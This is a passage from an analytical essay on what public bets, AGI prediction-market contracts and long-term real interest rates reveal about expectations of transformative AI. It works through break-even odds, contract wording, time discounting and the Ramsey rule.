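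Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had helped to tighten task 10, made his own bet in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher. Litt would pay $750 if, by 2030, AI could write without human help number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay $250. Litt conceded in August 2026. He explained in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that AI hadn't met the condition yet, but he expected it to very soon. He had been wrong about the dates, and had also thought AI would need more of a human mathematician's skills than it did.

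The money probably doesn't explain Litt's candour, since conceding early meant paying up to three years before he had to. He also judged the bet himself. But its terms gave him a definite position to abandon, which a remark about AI being overhyped would not have done.

The largest of these bets is on economic growth, so it bears more directly on transformative AI. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 in August that US output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll bet $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000 against them. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump won't count.

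| Who expects the event, and who doesn't | Event | Stakes | Break-even chance of the event | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil; Kapor | Computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | $20,000 in total | 50% | Open |
| Brundage; Marcus | AI can do 8 of 10 tasks by end of 2027 | $20,000; $2,000 | 91% | Open |
| Besiroglu; Litt | AI can write top-journal number theory papers by 2030 | $250; $750 | 25% | Litt conceded |
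| MacAskill and two others; Moll and Ho | 15% growth in a year by end of 2033 | $60,000; $240,000 | 20% | Open |

At these odds, anyone who gives explosive growth more than a 20% chance expects to profit, so MacAskill's side needn't think it likely. The threshold rises if a dollar will matter less to them in a much richer world. If it will be worth half as much to them, winning $240,000 will be equivalent to winning $120,000 now, and they break even at 33%.

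### Betting on the end of the world

A simple bet on human extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be alive to collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI may kill everyone, solved this by having the sceptic pay first (Caplan, 2017). Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

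*My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the detailed terms of Caplan's bet. Caplan wins if there are still any biological humans on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an obedient AGI to end the world. The bet is still open.

To find the extinction risk at which Yudkowsky breaks even, suppose at first that he values a dollar in 2030 as much as one in 2017, after inflation. He gets $100 and has a chance S of having to pay $200. He breaks even when 200 × S = 100, so when the world has a 50% chance of surviving. If the risk h is the same in each of the 13 years, then

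(1 − h)¹³ = 0.5, which gives h = 5.2% a year.

Most people care somewhat less about future money, apart from any fear of extinction. If Yudkowsky discounts it at a yearly rate d, the condition becomes

200 × ((1 − h)/(1 + d))¹³ = 100, or h = 1 − (1 + d)/1.055,

where 1.055 is the thirteenth root of 2.

| Yearly discount on future money | Break-even extinction risk per year | Break-even risk over 13 years |
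|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 35% |
| 4% | 1.4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 0% |

Yudkowsky could have taken out a loan instead, so his bet doesn't reveal a belief in an extinction risk of a few per cent a year. A $100 loan at 2% above inflation would have cost him $129 in 2030 rather than $200, and the bank couldn't collect after an extinction either. The loan is better for him if he sees any chance of survival, and equally good if he is certain of extinction. The bet makes financial sense only for someone who can't borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation.

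Caplan's side of the bet works the same way. If he had saved his $100 at 2%, he would have $129 in 2030, provided the world survived, and the bet gives him $200 under the same condition. He should take it even if he thinks extinction is likely, as long as he would have saved the money anyway. Caplan more or less agrees, since he regards it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, and he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause. Yudkowsky's stated motive had little to do with money. He wanted Caplan's record of winning public bets on the side of survival.

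Caplan has since made a similar bet with Greg Colbourn (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Colbourn received $250 and must repay $500, plus inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Because the money doubles in under four years, he is paying at least 19% a year above inflation, and he breaks even, without discounting, only if the risk of extinction is at least 16% a year. Ordinary loans are far cheaper, so he seems to have paid for the chance to make his point in public.

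*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes an earlier, larger bet. A donor who wanted more money for animal charities prepaid Colbourn €10,000, betting that humanity would survive to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had a roughly 90% chance of leading to doom. The donor put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Both would have accepted a very wide range of terms, so the terms they chose couldn't show how far apart their estimates were.

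Caplan asks why people who fear AI don't borrow heavily to enjoy their last years. For many of them, the risk they expect is too low to justify the interest. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance within ten years puts the risk at about 2.2% a year. If she can borrow at 4% above inflation and doesn't discount the future, borrowing is worthwhile only if the yearly risk is above 3.8%. By her own estimate, she also has an 80% chance of being left with the debt. Caplan's question makes more sense for people who think extinction is close and nearly certain.

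### "Are you short the market?"

Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, applies a broader test to pessimists by asking whether they are short the market, meaning that they hold a position that gains when share prices fall. In Marginal Revolution's *But are you short the market?* (2022), he asked this of people who predicted the collapse of American democracy, and contrasted them with Argentinians, who distrust their economy and go to the trouble of opening dollar accounts abroad.

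In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he wrote that effective altruists, who try to do good by calculation and often worry about AI, had given him ten replies he considered plainly wrong. He complained that none of them had offered to study finance and find a way to make such a bet. By August 2026, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he was suggesting that they keep most of their money in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts, which pay only if the market falls a long way.

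Buying puts answers the most obvious objection to short selling, that losses keep growing while shares rise, because a buyer of puts can lose only what they cost. It doesn't answer the objection Cowen quotes from the writer Tom Chivers, who mostly expects AI to enrich the economy but sees some risk that it kills everyone. His puts would probably expire worthless, and if AI did kill everyone, he wouldn't be alive to collect. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* makes the same point about insurance, which is useless if the insurer has died too.

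Cowen replies that many disasters would frighten investors well before the end, leaving time to sell the puts and spend the money. The puts are worth buying only if that is likely enough. Suppose that each $1 spent on puts pays $20 if the market crashes that year, so a buyer breaks even if a crash has a 5% chance. Suppose also that ordinary crashes have a 4% chance and that she puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%. If half of such catastrophes would start with a crash and leave her time to use the money, her total chance of a payout she can use is 5.5%, and the puts are a good buy. If only a fifth would, the total is 4.6% and the puts are a bad buy, even if she is terrified of AI.

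In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen says that people who expect no warning must also think their arguments will never persuade any more investors, which he takes as a sign that the arguments are weak. But investors could be persuaded that AI is dangerous and still keep their shares, because the same AI might make companies enormous profits first. Fear of AI did spread in 2026, and one clear effect was that some shares rose. According to the Hindustan Times article, worries about AI-enabled hacking helped to more than double the share price of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike in six months. Cowen was right that people can trade on early signs of trouble, but betting against the whole market would have been a poor way to do it.

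Many people who fear AI have bet on it. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says they mostly give him optimistic investment advice: buy the chip maker Nvidia, or buy call options that pay if the whole market soars. They expect AI to transform the economy and think this could end in extinction, and for an investor the first belief matters more. Cowen dismisses such purchases as easy bets, since shares tend to earn a normal return even for people whose theory is wrong. He's right to dismiss them as evidence of fear, because an optimist would buy the same things. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing that those who fear AI are so hard to tell apart from the optimists.

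Money may also matter less after AGI, because everyone is either rich or dead. Someone who believes this has little reason to trade in either direction, so we can't infer her timeline from her portfolio. Even if she does trade, a correct position can lose money if a fall in prices forces her to sell early. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira went through Cowen's challenge in October and made a concession only on interest rates.

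### What a bet adds to a stated probability

Cowen and Caplan have argued for years over which kind of stake shows what a person thinks. Cowen compares small personal bets to loyalty to a sports team and would rather look at someone's whole portfolio, career and way of life. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, on Bet On It, Caplan replies that portfolios are bets on a narrow range of tightly bundled questions. Caplan's argument is stronger on AI timelines, because a bet, unlike a share index, can specify a date.

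But a bet shows only a limit on the bettor's belief. If Besiroglu was betting for profit, we can infer that he gave AI more than a 25% chance, but a stated probability of 40% or 90% would have been more informative. The stakes usually do little to make up for this. Most of these sums are too small to make a well-paid person reconsider, and a large bet can mislead if its terms differ from the question it seems to be about. The blogger Scott Alexander won $250,000 on a bet related to the origins of Covid-19, which he thinks were natural. As he explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, the bet was about whether superforecasters would change their minds within two years. He took it partly because of the case for a natural origin, but at least as much because decisive new evidence rarely turns up so late.

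Being wrong in public probably hurts the bettors more than losing the money. If AI falls short, Marcus will be able to point to Brundage's 10 to 1 odds for years. Publicity can also be the reason to bet. deBoer says in the subtitle of *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that offering a wager is now the only way to get scepticism taken seriously. Refusing a bet is harder to interpret. According to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022), Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk about AGI in 2022, other people raised the pool to $500,000, and Musk never answered. He may have had doubts, or the sum may have been too small to interest him.

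Bets are most useful for making people say exactly what they mean. Marcus and Brundage had to decide how long an obituary should be and how many proofs count as "arbitrary", and few public forecasts of AGI are as specific. Tabarrok's suggestion to Silver would also give us a probability. If Brundage had offered to take either side at 10 to 1, he would have told us that he put the chance at about 91%, and anyone who thought that too high or too low could have bet against him.

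## Contracts that pay if AGI is announced

Kalshi and Polymarket have both listed contracts on AGI. The exchange writes the terms, whereas Marcus and Brundage had to agree on every word of their bet themselves. Anyone with a few dollars can trade, and the price is public. Each contract has a deadline and pays either $1 or nothing, so its price looks like the most literal market forecast of an AI timeline.

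Kalshi offers contracts with several deadlines that pay if any company officially announces before the deadline that it has achieved AGI. According to PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, prices on 28 March 2026 implied a 51% chance of an announcement before April 2028, 56% before 2029, 57% before 2030 and 62% before 2031. The July 2028 contract stood at 48%, which is inconsistent with 51% for April because any announcement before April also comes before July.

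Polymarket's contract is narrower. It pays if OpenAI or one of its official representatives announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created an AGI. Trading began on 28 October 2025.

| Date in 2026 | Price of "yes" on Polymarket |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | 9 cents |
| 27 April | 16 cents |
| Mid-May | 14 cents |
| 3 June | 12 cents |

The earliest figure comes from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years*, and the April figure comes from Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*. The May price comes from a copy of Polymarket's page for *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, and the June price comes from ClearMarket, a site that grades how clearly contracts are worded.

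The Polymarket prices were based on very little money. Trading since the launch totaled $78,330 by 3 June. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* lists 504 traders and 3,371 transactions that month, so the average trade was about $23. Volume includes every resale, so the amount at risk at any one time (the open interest) was probably smaller. Struct's list of May trades includes one person who bought 15 "yes" shares for $1.88 and sold them the same day for $1.61. For comparison, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in one week.

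The play-money traders forecast well despite small stakes, but they had many questions, quick results and a ranking to climb. Polymarket's AGI contract had only $9,139 of orders waiting, so one person with a few thousand dollars and a strong opinion could have moved the price a long way.

### An announcement is a company's choice

A company can announce AGI without having it, or have it and say nothing. Write g for the chance that AGI exists by the deadline, a for the chance of an announcement if it does, and f for the chance of an announcement if it doesn't. Then

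chance of an announcement = g × a + (1 − g) × f.

If a is 90%, the chance of AGI implied by Kalshi's 62% price for an announcement before 2031 depends almost entirely on how likely traders think a false or premature announcement is.

| Chance of an announcement without AGI | Chance of AGI behind a 62% price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 60% | 7% |

The chance of a false alarm could well be high, because a single press release from any company is enough to trigger a payout. So the price doesn't contradict Metaculus, whose users at about that time put the chance of AGI before 2031 below 50%. Commentators often treat such prices as the chance of AGI itself, without allowing for false alarms. TechBullion, for example, reported a Kalshi price of 40% as the chance of OpenAI achieving AGI by 2030, and a Polymarket price of 9% as the chance of AGI by 2027.

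A commercial agreement has also reduced OpenAI's incentive to announce AGI. Its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were once due to stop when it reached AGI. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* recounts that on 27 April 2026 the two companies agreed to continue the payments through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Polymarket's price fell from 16% that day to 12% five weeks later. The shorter time left would by itself have lowered the price to about 14%. The other two points may reflect traders noticing that OpenAI had lost a motive to declare AGI, but in a market this small they could also be due to one person trading on a whim.

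The hardest case for the contract came on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked about AGI, he said that for him personally, "I do think we're there".

Brockman is surely an official representative of OpenAI, but it isn't clear that he announced anything. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials contained no formal claim to AGI. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, he sidestepped the question of whether OpenAI had officially declared AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that he believed Astra met the bar for AGI, but also that he said, more tentatively, that people might look back in a couple of years and decide AGI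 began at about this model. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days earlier.

A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". He was talking about Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Kalshi's contract requires a company to announce that it has achieved AGI itself, so Huang's statement about OpenAI's model presumably doesn't count.

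Polymarket's contract had apparently not paid out by 7 September, since the headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) advertised bettors' views on what OpenAI would announce before 2027. Anyone can propose a result on Polymarket, and it stands if nobody disputes it within two hours. Disputed cases can go to a vote on UMA, an outside settlement system. The contract's rules list OpenAI's own information and a consensus of credible reporting as sources. ClearMarket gave the rules a C for clarity, partly because they don't specify what happens if the sources conflict. The sources arguably did conflict in September, when there were headlines about the AGI era but no formal claim from OpenAI.

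The two exchanges may rule differently on the same event. After this year's Super Bowl, traders argued over whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing on stage counted as a performance. Polymarket decided that it did, while Kalshi more or less refunded everyone, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

Such disputes are unusual. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), 98.6% of the Kalshi contracts past their closing date had a definite yes or no outcome. But most of those contracts concerned sport or cryptocurrency prices, where the outcome needs no interpretation. Someone who bought "yes" on Polymarket in June because they foresaw a model like Astra was right about the technology but could still lose because of the contract's wording.

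### What it costs to wait

Kalshi's longer contracts have a further problem, which is that they tie up money for years. Suppose traders can earn 4.5% a year elsewhere, and a contract has a 95% chance of paying $1 in five years. On average it will be worth 95 cents, but a trader shouldn't pay more today than

0.95 / 1.045⁵ = 76 cents.

If the price is 85 cents, then, nobody who knows the true probability will buy either "yes" or "no." A "no" share will be worth 5 cents on average, or 4 cents today. But the exchange collects a full dollar for each pair of "yes" and "no" shares, so "no" costs 15 cents, and it would cost 4 only if "yes" cost 96. Any price between 76 and 96 cents can therefore persist, even if every trader knows that the chance is 95%.

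The same thing happens at every probability. Let D be today's value of a dollar that is certain to be paid when the contract settles. A trader who thinks the probability is p will buy "yes" if its price is below p × D, and "no" if the price of "yes" is above 1 − (1 − p) × D. The gap between those two prices is 1 − D, which at 4.5% interest is 20 cents for a five-year wait and about 4 cents for a one-year wait.

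In March, a "yes" contract on Kalshi for an AGI announcement before 2031 cost about 62 cents. If the exchange paid no interest and winners were paid only at the deadline, a trader would have bought "yes" only if she put the chance above 76%, and bet against it only if she put the chance below 53%. A trader who put the chance at 72%, ten points above the market price, would therefore not have traded.

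Buyers of "yes" would presumably be paid soon after an early announcement, while buyers of "no" must wait for the deadline. Sceptics' money is therefore tied up for longer, which probably raises the price of "yes" somewhat. But the people most convinced that AGI is coming may have the least reason to buy the contract, because they may expect to earn more from AI shares. Someone who expects those shares to return 15% a year wouldn't pay 62 cents even for a guaranteed dollar at the end of 2030, because she expects 62 cents of shares to be worth about $1.20 by then.

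The long wait for a payout may also explain why Kalshi's inconsistent prices lasted. A trader could have bought "yes" for July 2028 at 48 cents and "no" for April 2028 at 49 cents. Whatever happened, at least one contract would have paid $1, for a profit of at least 3 cents on the 97 she spent. Over two years, that is only 1.5% a year. Interest from Kalshi would have added to that, but fees and the gap between buying and selling prices can easily use up 3 cents.

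### How far waiting distorts prices

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a model by Werner Antweiler in which the distortion makes the prices of distant contracts drift towards 50 cents. If a contract worth 20 cents costs 18, a buyer of "yes" gains 2 cents on an outlay of 18, or 11%. If it costs 22, a buyer of "no" gains 2 cents on an outlay of 78, or less than 3%. Traders therefore correct a price that is too low much sooner than one that is too high. The reverse is true for contracts above 50 cents.

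Page and Clemen (2013) found this pattern in real markets, using more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an older exchange. Prices were fairly accurate shortly before the result, but long before it, unlikely events were priced too high and likely ones too low. Maresca puts the bias they found at 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

Le has much more data, with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. He estimates a correction with the same form as the extremizing formula for prediction polls, choosing the exponent to fit how the contracts turned out. An exponent of 1 means prices need no correction. On Kalshi the average exponent was 0.99 for trades in the last hour and 1.32 for trades more than a month ahead. At 1.32, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 75%, and 12 cents to about 7%.

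These averages combine subjects with very different exponents. More than a month ahead, the exponent was 1.74 for sport and 1.73 for politics, but 0.96 for entertainment. Le has no category for AI. If AGI contracts behave like entertainment, Polymarket's price of 12 cents in June implied a probability of about 13%, and if they behave like sport, it implied 3%. Larger trades were not better calibrated in Kalshi's political markets, where prices in trades of over 100 contracts were squeezed further towards 50% than those in single-contract trades. The evidence for this on Polymarket was weak.

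Le measures the size of the pattern but can't show that waiting causes it. Gebele and Matthes (2026) come closer to showing this in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, which looks at bets that were almost sure to win. For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could pay 96 cents for a share that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. That price makes more sense as the terms of a loan than as a 4% chance of the Second Coming. A buyer would earn about 4.2% for leaving the money with Polymarket for most of a year.

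Gebele and Matthes took every Polymarket contract listed up to the end of 2025 and kept those that lasted at least two weeks and had one side at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row. They dropped any that later reversed sharply. They used the highest prices at each distance from settlement to estimate how much traders discount money that is locked up. Correcting for this discount removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency for near-certain contracts to be cheaper when settlement was further away. Some of what the correction removed may have been real doubt about the outcome, because the sample excludes contracts that looked safe and then collapsed. The remaining contracts therefore seem safer in hindsight than they did to the people trading them.

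Both exchanges now pay interest to reduce the problem. Kalshi began in October 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% reward on certain long-dated positions in September 2025. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no contract lasting more than a year and a half had run entirely under these policies, so he tested the effect of interest in simulated markets with AI language models as the traders. The markets lasted either four days or two years, each with and without interest, and the traders always had the same information. Since Maresca had set the true probability, he could measure the error in the price directly.

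| Simulated market | Share of traders' wealth in the market |
|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 74.9% |
| Two years, no interest | 16.9% |
| Two years, with interest | 61.6% |

The longer wait biased prices by 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 in an extension of Antweiler's model. Interest restored about 83% of the lost accuracy, mainly by bringing traders back.

Human traders would probably do worse. In other experiments, markets made up of language models have priced assets more rationally than human ones, and Kalshi's 2031 contract requires a much longer wait than two years. Interest is also an imperfect remedy, because it matches the return on a savings account, not the stock market. Kalshi and Polymarket calculate it on a position's current value, so someone who pays $500 for shares that fall to $250 earns interest on $250. Still, if interest cut the return a trader gives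 up from 4.5% a year to 1%, the range of beliefs that would keep her out of Kalshi's 2031 contract would shrink from 53–76% to about 60–65%.

### Whose belief is the price?

Even without a cost of waiting, a contract's price can differ from traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a model in which every trader has the same amount to spend and cares only about expected profit. Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies spend everything on "yes", and those who think it is less likely spend everything on "no".

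Suppose the price settles at 60 cents. For each pair of shares, a "yes" buyer pays 60 cents and a "no" buyer pays 40 cents, so 60% of the money, and therefore 60% of the traders, must be on the "yes" side. We learn only that these traders put the chance above 60% and the others put it below. The average belief could be as low as about 36%, if the "yes" buyers all believe just over 60% and the "no" buyers believe 0% (0.6 × 60%). It could be as high as about 84%, if the "yes" buyers are certain and the "no" buyers believe just under 60% (60% + 0.4 × 60%).

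For a price π, the average belief can lie anywhere from π² to 2π − π². Kalshi's price of 62 cents would be consistent with an average belief between 38% and 86%, and Polymarket's price of 12 cents would be consistent with an average between 1% and 23%.

Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in the same year that real people don't bet everything on a slight disagreement with the price. They considered traders with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same. If such a trader believes the probability is p, and p is above the price π, she stakes a fraction (p − π)/(1 − π) of her wealth on "yes". When the price is 60 cents, she stakes 2.5% of her wealth if she believes the probability is 61%, and 75% if she believes it is 90%. Because stakes in this model reflect how strongly people disagree with the price, the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth.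 In Manski's first extreme case, the price would fall from 60 cents to 36, which is the average belief.

If traders have other moderate attitudes to risk, the price is usually still close to the average belief. The gap is largest when beliefs vary widely and the price is near $0 or $1. Polymarket's AGI contract meets both conditions, since people's views on AGI differ widely and the contract trades near 10 cents.

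Wolfers and Zitzewitz probably have the better description of careful traders, but their result also shows that the price weights traders' opinions by how much money they have in the market. Someone with $50,000 counts a thousand times as much as someone with $50, and people who stay out because of the wait for a payout or because their employer forbids trading don't count at all. Those barred by their employers probably include many of the people who know most about AI.

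### Trading by people inside the labs

An OpenAI employee might know weeks in advance that the company is about to announce AGI. If she buys "yes", the price rises and everyone else learns something. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want accurate forecasts. Alchian, for example, identified lithium from share prices at a time when people could legally trade on secret knowledge.

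But other traders will protect themselves if they expect to trade against insiders. They may stop trading, or offer prices so poor that only an insider would accept them. A contract with $78,000 of volume has few ordinary traders, so insiders could be left with almost no one to trade with.

The employee may also be breaking her duty of confidentiality and the exchange's rules. The US commodities regulator supervises Kalshi. On Polymarket, people can trade through pseudonymous digital wallets, which makes an insider harder to identify. In June she could have won a few thousand dollars, or perhaps somewhat more, from the orders then waiting, but she would have risked losing a very well-paid job. The gain would hardly have been worth the risk, so we can't take a low price as a sign that people inside OpenAI expected no announcement.

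The most valuable inside knowledge for trading an announcement contract has little to do with AI. A press officer who has seen a draft statement knows more about the payout, even if they know nothing about the model, than a researcher who has seen a startling new model but may have no idea whether executives will call it AGI. Worse, an official representative could cause the payout by choosing to announce AGI. The temptation is small while the contract is tiny, but it would grow with the amount of money in the market.

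### What a better contract would pay on

Contracts on measured capabilities would make researchers' knowledge more valuable than press officers', but they need very exact terms. For example, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard. A contract that paid for "a score above 90%" without naming the set-up would have led to a dispute over whether it should pay.

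The measurement should also come from someone other than the company. OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, GDPval, covers 44 occupations and is closer to the company's definition of AGI than a set of puzzles. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch announcement. If a contract had depended on that score, OpenAI could have delayed the payout by not publishing it.

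Traders will put money into AI contracts with a clear result. By 14 August, a Kalshi contract on which company would have the best AI at the end of 2026 had drawn more than $8.7 million, over 100 times as much as Polymarket's AGI contract had by June. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* reports that Anthropic's Claude was the favourite at 66%. The contract pays according to the Arena ranking, which some company will always lead however slow or fast progress is, so the price gives no information about timelines. A contract on an absolute level of ability, such as the length of software task AI can complete in independent tests, would be more useful.

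Contracts could also be based on financial figures. Microsoft's 2023 contract with OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Profit is an odd way to define intelligence, but accountants can verify it, and an executive can't produce it by making an announcement. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* already splits one financial figure into ranges, with a 66% chance on $1.5 to $1.75 trillion, and had attracted $319,365. Similar markets on AI companies' combined revenue in each of the next several years would give a full probability distribution. But very useful software that falls short of AGI could also bring in high revenue, so revenue would be better evidence about AI's economic effect than about AGI itself.

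A contract could also pay depending on the hourly rental price of an AI chip. If AI could do most office work, running it would be worth nearly as much as the wages it saved, and companies would bid up the price of chips until supply caught up. But a power shortage or a new export rule could also raise the price, and a large enough supply of chips could keep it low even after AGI arrived. The rental price would be easier to interpret alongside a capability contract than alone.

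Short deadlines would help with all of these. A new contract could open each January on that year's AI capabilities or revenue. At an interest rate of 4.5% a year, its price could be off by about 4 cents before traders had a reason to correct it, compared with 20 cents for a five-year contract. Traders would also get a result every year. A one-year contract can't show whether AGI will arrive by 2031, but after three or four of them we would know whether these traders tend to expect too much of AI or too little.

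## What long-term interest rates say about transformative AI

AGI contracts attract little money and tie it up for years, but investors hold trillions of dollars of government bonds. Anyone who buys a 30-year bond has to consider what the money will be worth to them in 30 years. If many investors expected AI to make them enormously rich or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and governments would have to pay more interest to borrow from them.

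Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and later turned it into a paper, with a new version in 2026. The argument concerns real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the United States these are easiest to see in the yields of Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose principal rises with consumer prices. Someone who buys a 30-year TIPS at a yield of 3% and holds it to maturity earns about 3% a year above inflation.

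### Rich or dead

The argument rests on a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule. With extinction risk written separately, it is

r = ρ + δ + γg.

The real interest rate is r, and the growth rate of consumption per person is g. Impatience, ρ, is the return people want for waiting even if they will be no richer later. The annual risk of human extinction is δ, and lenders want compensation for it because they may not be alive to spend the repayment. The curvature of utility, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

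| Case (γ = 1) | Impatience | Extinction risk per year | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Explosive growth | 1% | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Ordinary growth with extinction risk | 1% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

The 30% figure comes from Chow and colleagues, who define the good outcome of transformative AI as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Economists' estimates of γ usually run from about 0.5 to 5, so 30% growth would imply a real rate between 16% and 151%. Real rates never went above 5% in Chow and colleagues' data.

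Hopes of an AI boom and fear of extinction should both raise real interest rates. This gives bonds an advantage over shares, because hopes of a boom might raise share prices while fear of extinction lowers them, and the two effects could cancel out. But we can't tell from a high yield whether investors expect a boom or extinction.

### When investors aren't sure

Those examples assume that investors know what will happen. The effect is much smaller if they only think it might happen, and it also depends on the bond's maturity.

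A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $100 in ten years is worth $74.41 today at an ordinary real rate of 3%. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that, before the ten years are up, AI will have killed them or made them so rich that $100 means nothing to them. The payment matters to them only in the other 80% of cases, so they will pay 80% as much, or $59.53. At that price the bond yields 5.3%. If the bond and the 20% chance both cover 30 years instead, the yield rises only to 3.8%.

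| Chance of being dead or extremely rich before the bond matures | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 11.2% |

People value their savings most in futures where they have little else, so the futures without an AI boom largely determine what they will pay for a bond. Putting average growth into the Ramsey rule ignores this and would give a much higher rate. With a 20% chance of 30% growth and an 80% chance of 2% growth, average growth is 7.6%, which puts the rate at 8.6%.

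The yields in the table are close to the highest that each probability could produce. If AI only doubled people's incomes, a dollar would keep half its value (with γ at 1), and a 20% chance of that would raise the ten-year yield to about 4.1%. The growth that MacAskill bet on, at least 15% in a single year, would add only about 1.2 percentage points to the ten-year yield even if everyone knew that one such year was coming within the decade.

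### Do real rates follow growth?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested the link between growth and interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They used ten-year forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics had collected from professional forecasters in 89 countries over about 30 years. Where a country issued inflation-linked bonds, they used the yields on those bonds to measure real rates. For a much larger sample, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds. In both cases they also subtracted an allowance for the risk of government default.

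The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose, on average, when expected GDP growth was one point higher.

| What they compared | Inflation-linked bonds | Ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.89 |

All of these estimates are positive and statistically significant. Chow and colleagues trust the regressions on changes more than those on levels. The average estimate across all their regressions on changes, including some that used consumption instead of GDP, was 0.53, meaning that a rise of one percentage point in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in interest rates.

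However, expected growth explained at most 27% of the differences in real rates, and only 1% or 2% in several of the regressions. The direction of causation is also uncertain. When companies have many good investment opportunities, they borrow more and the economy later grows faster, so rates and growth would rise together even if no household saved less. Chow and colleagues planned to test causation using news about patents, but had not finished the test in the 2023 version.

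Extrapolating from these results to transformative AI is also a big step. To avoid outliers, Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which a country's growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. If real rates rise by 0.53 points for each point of growth, a jump from 2% to 30% growth would raise them by about 15 points. That is about half the increase the formula gives with γ at 1, but still very large.

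There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, because nobody has a reliable record of how the risk has changed. The best available evidence is about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that whole economies react this way to a threat from AI.

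### From below zero to 3%

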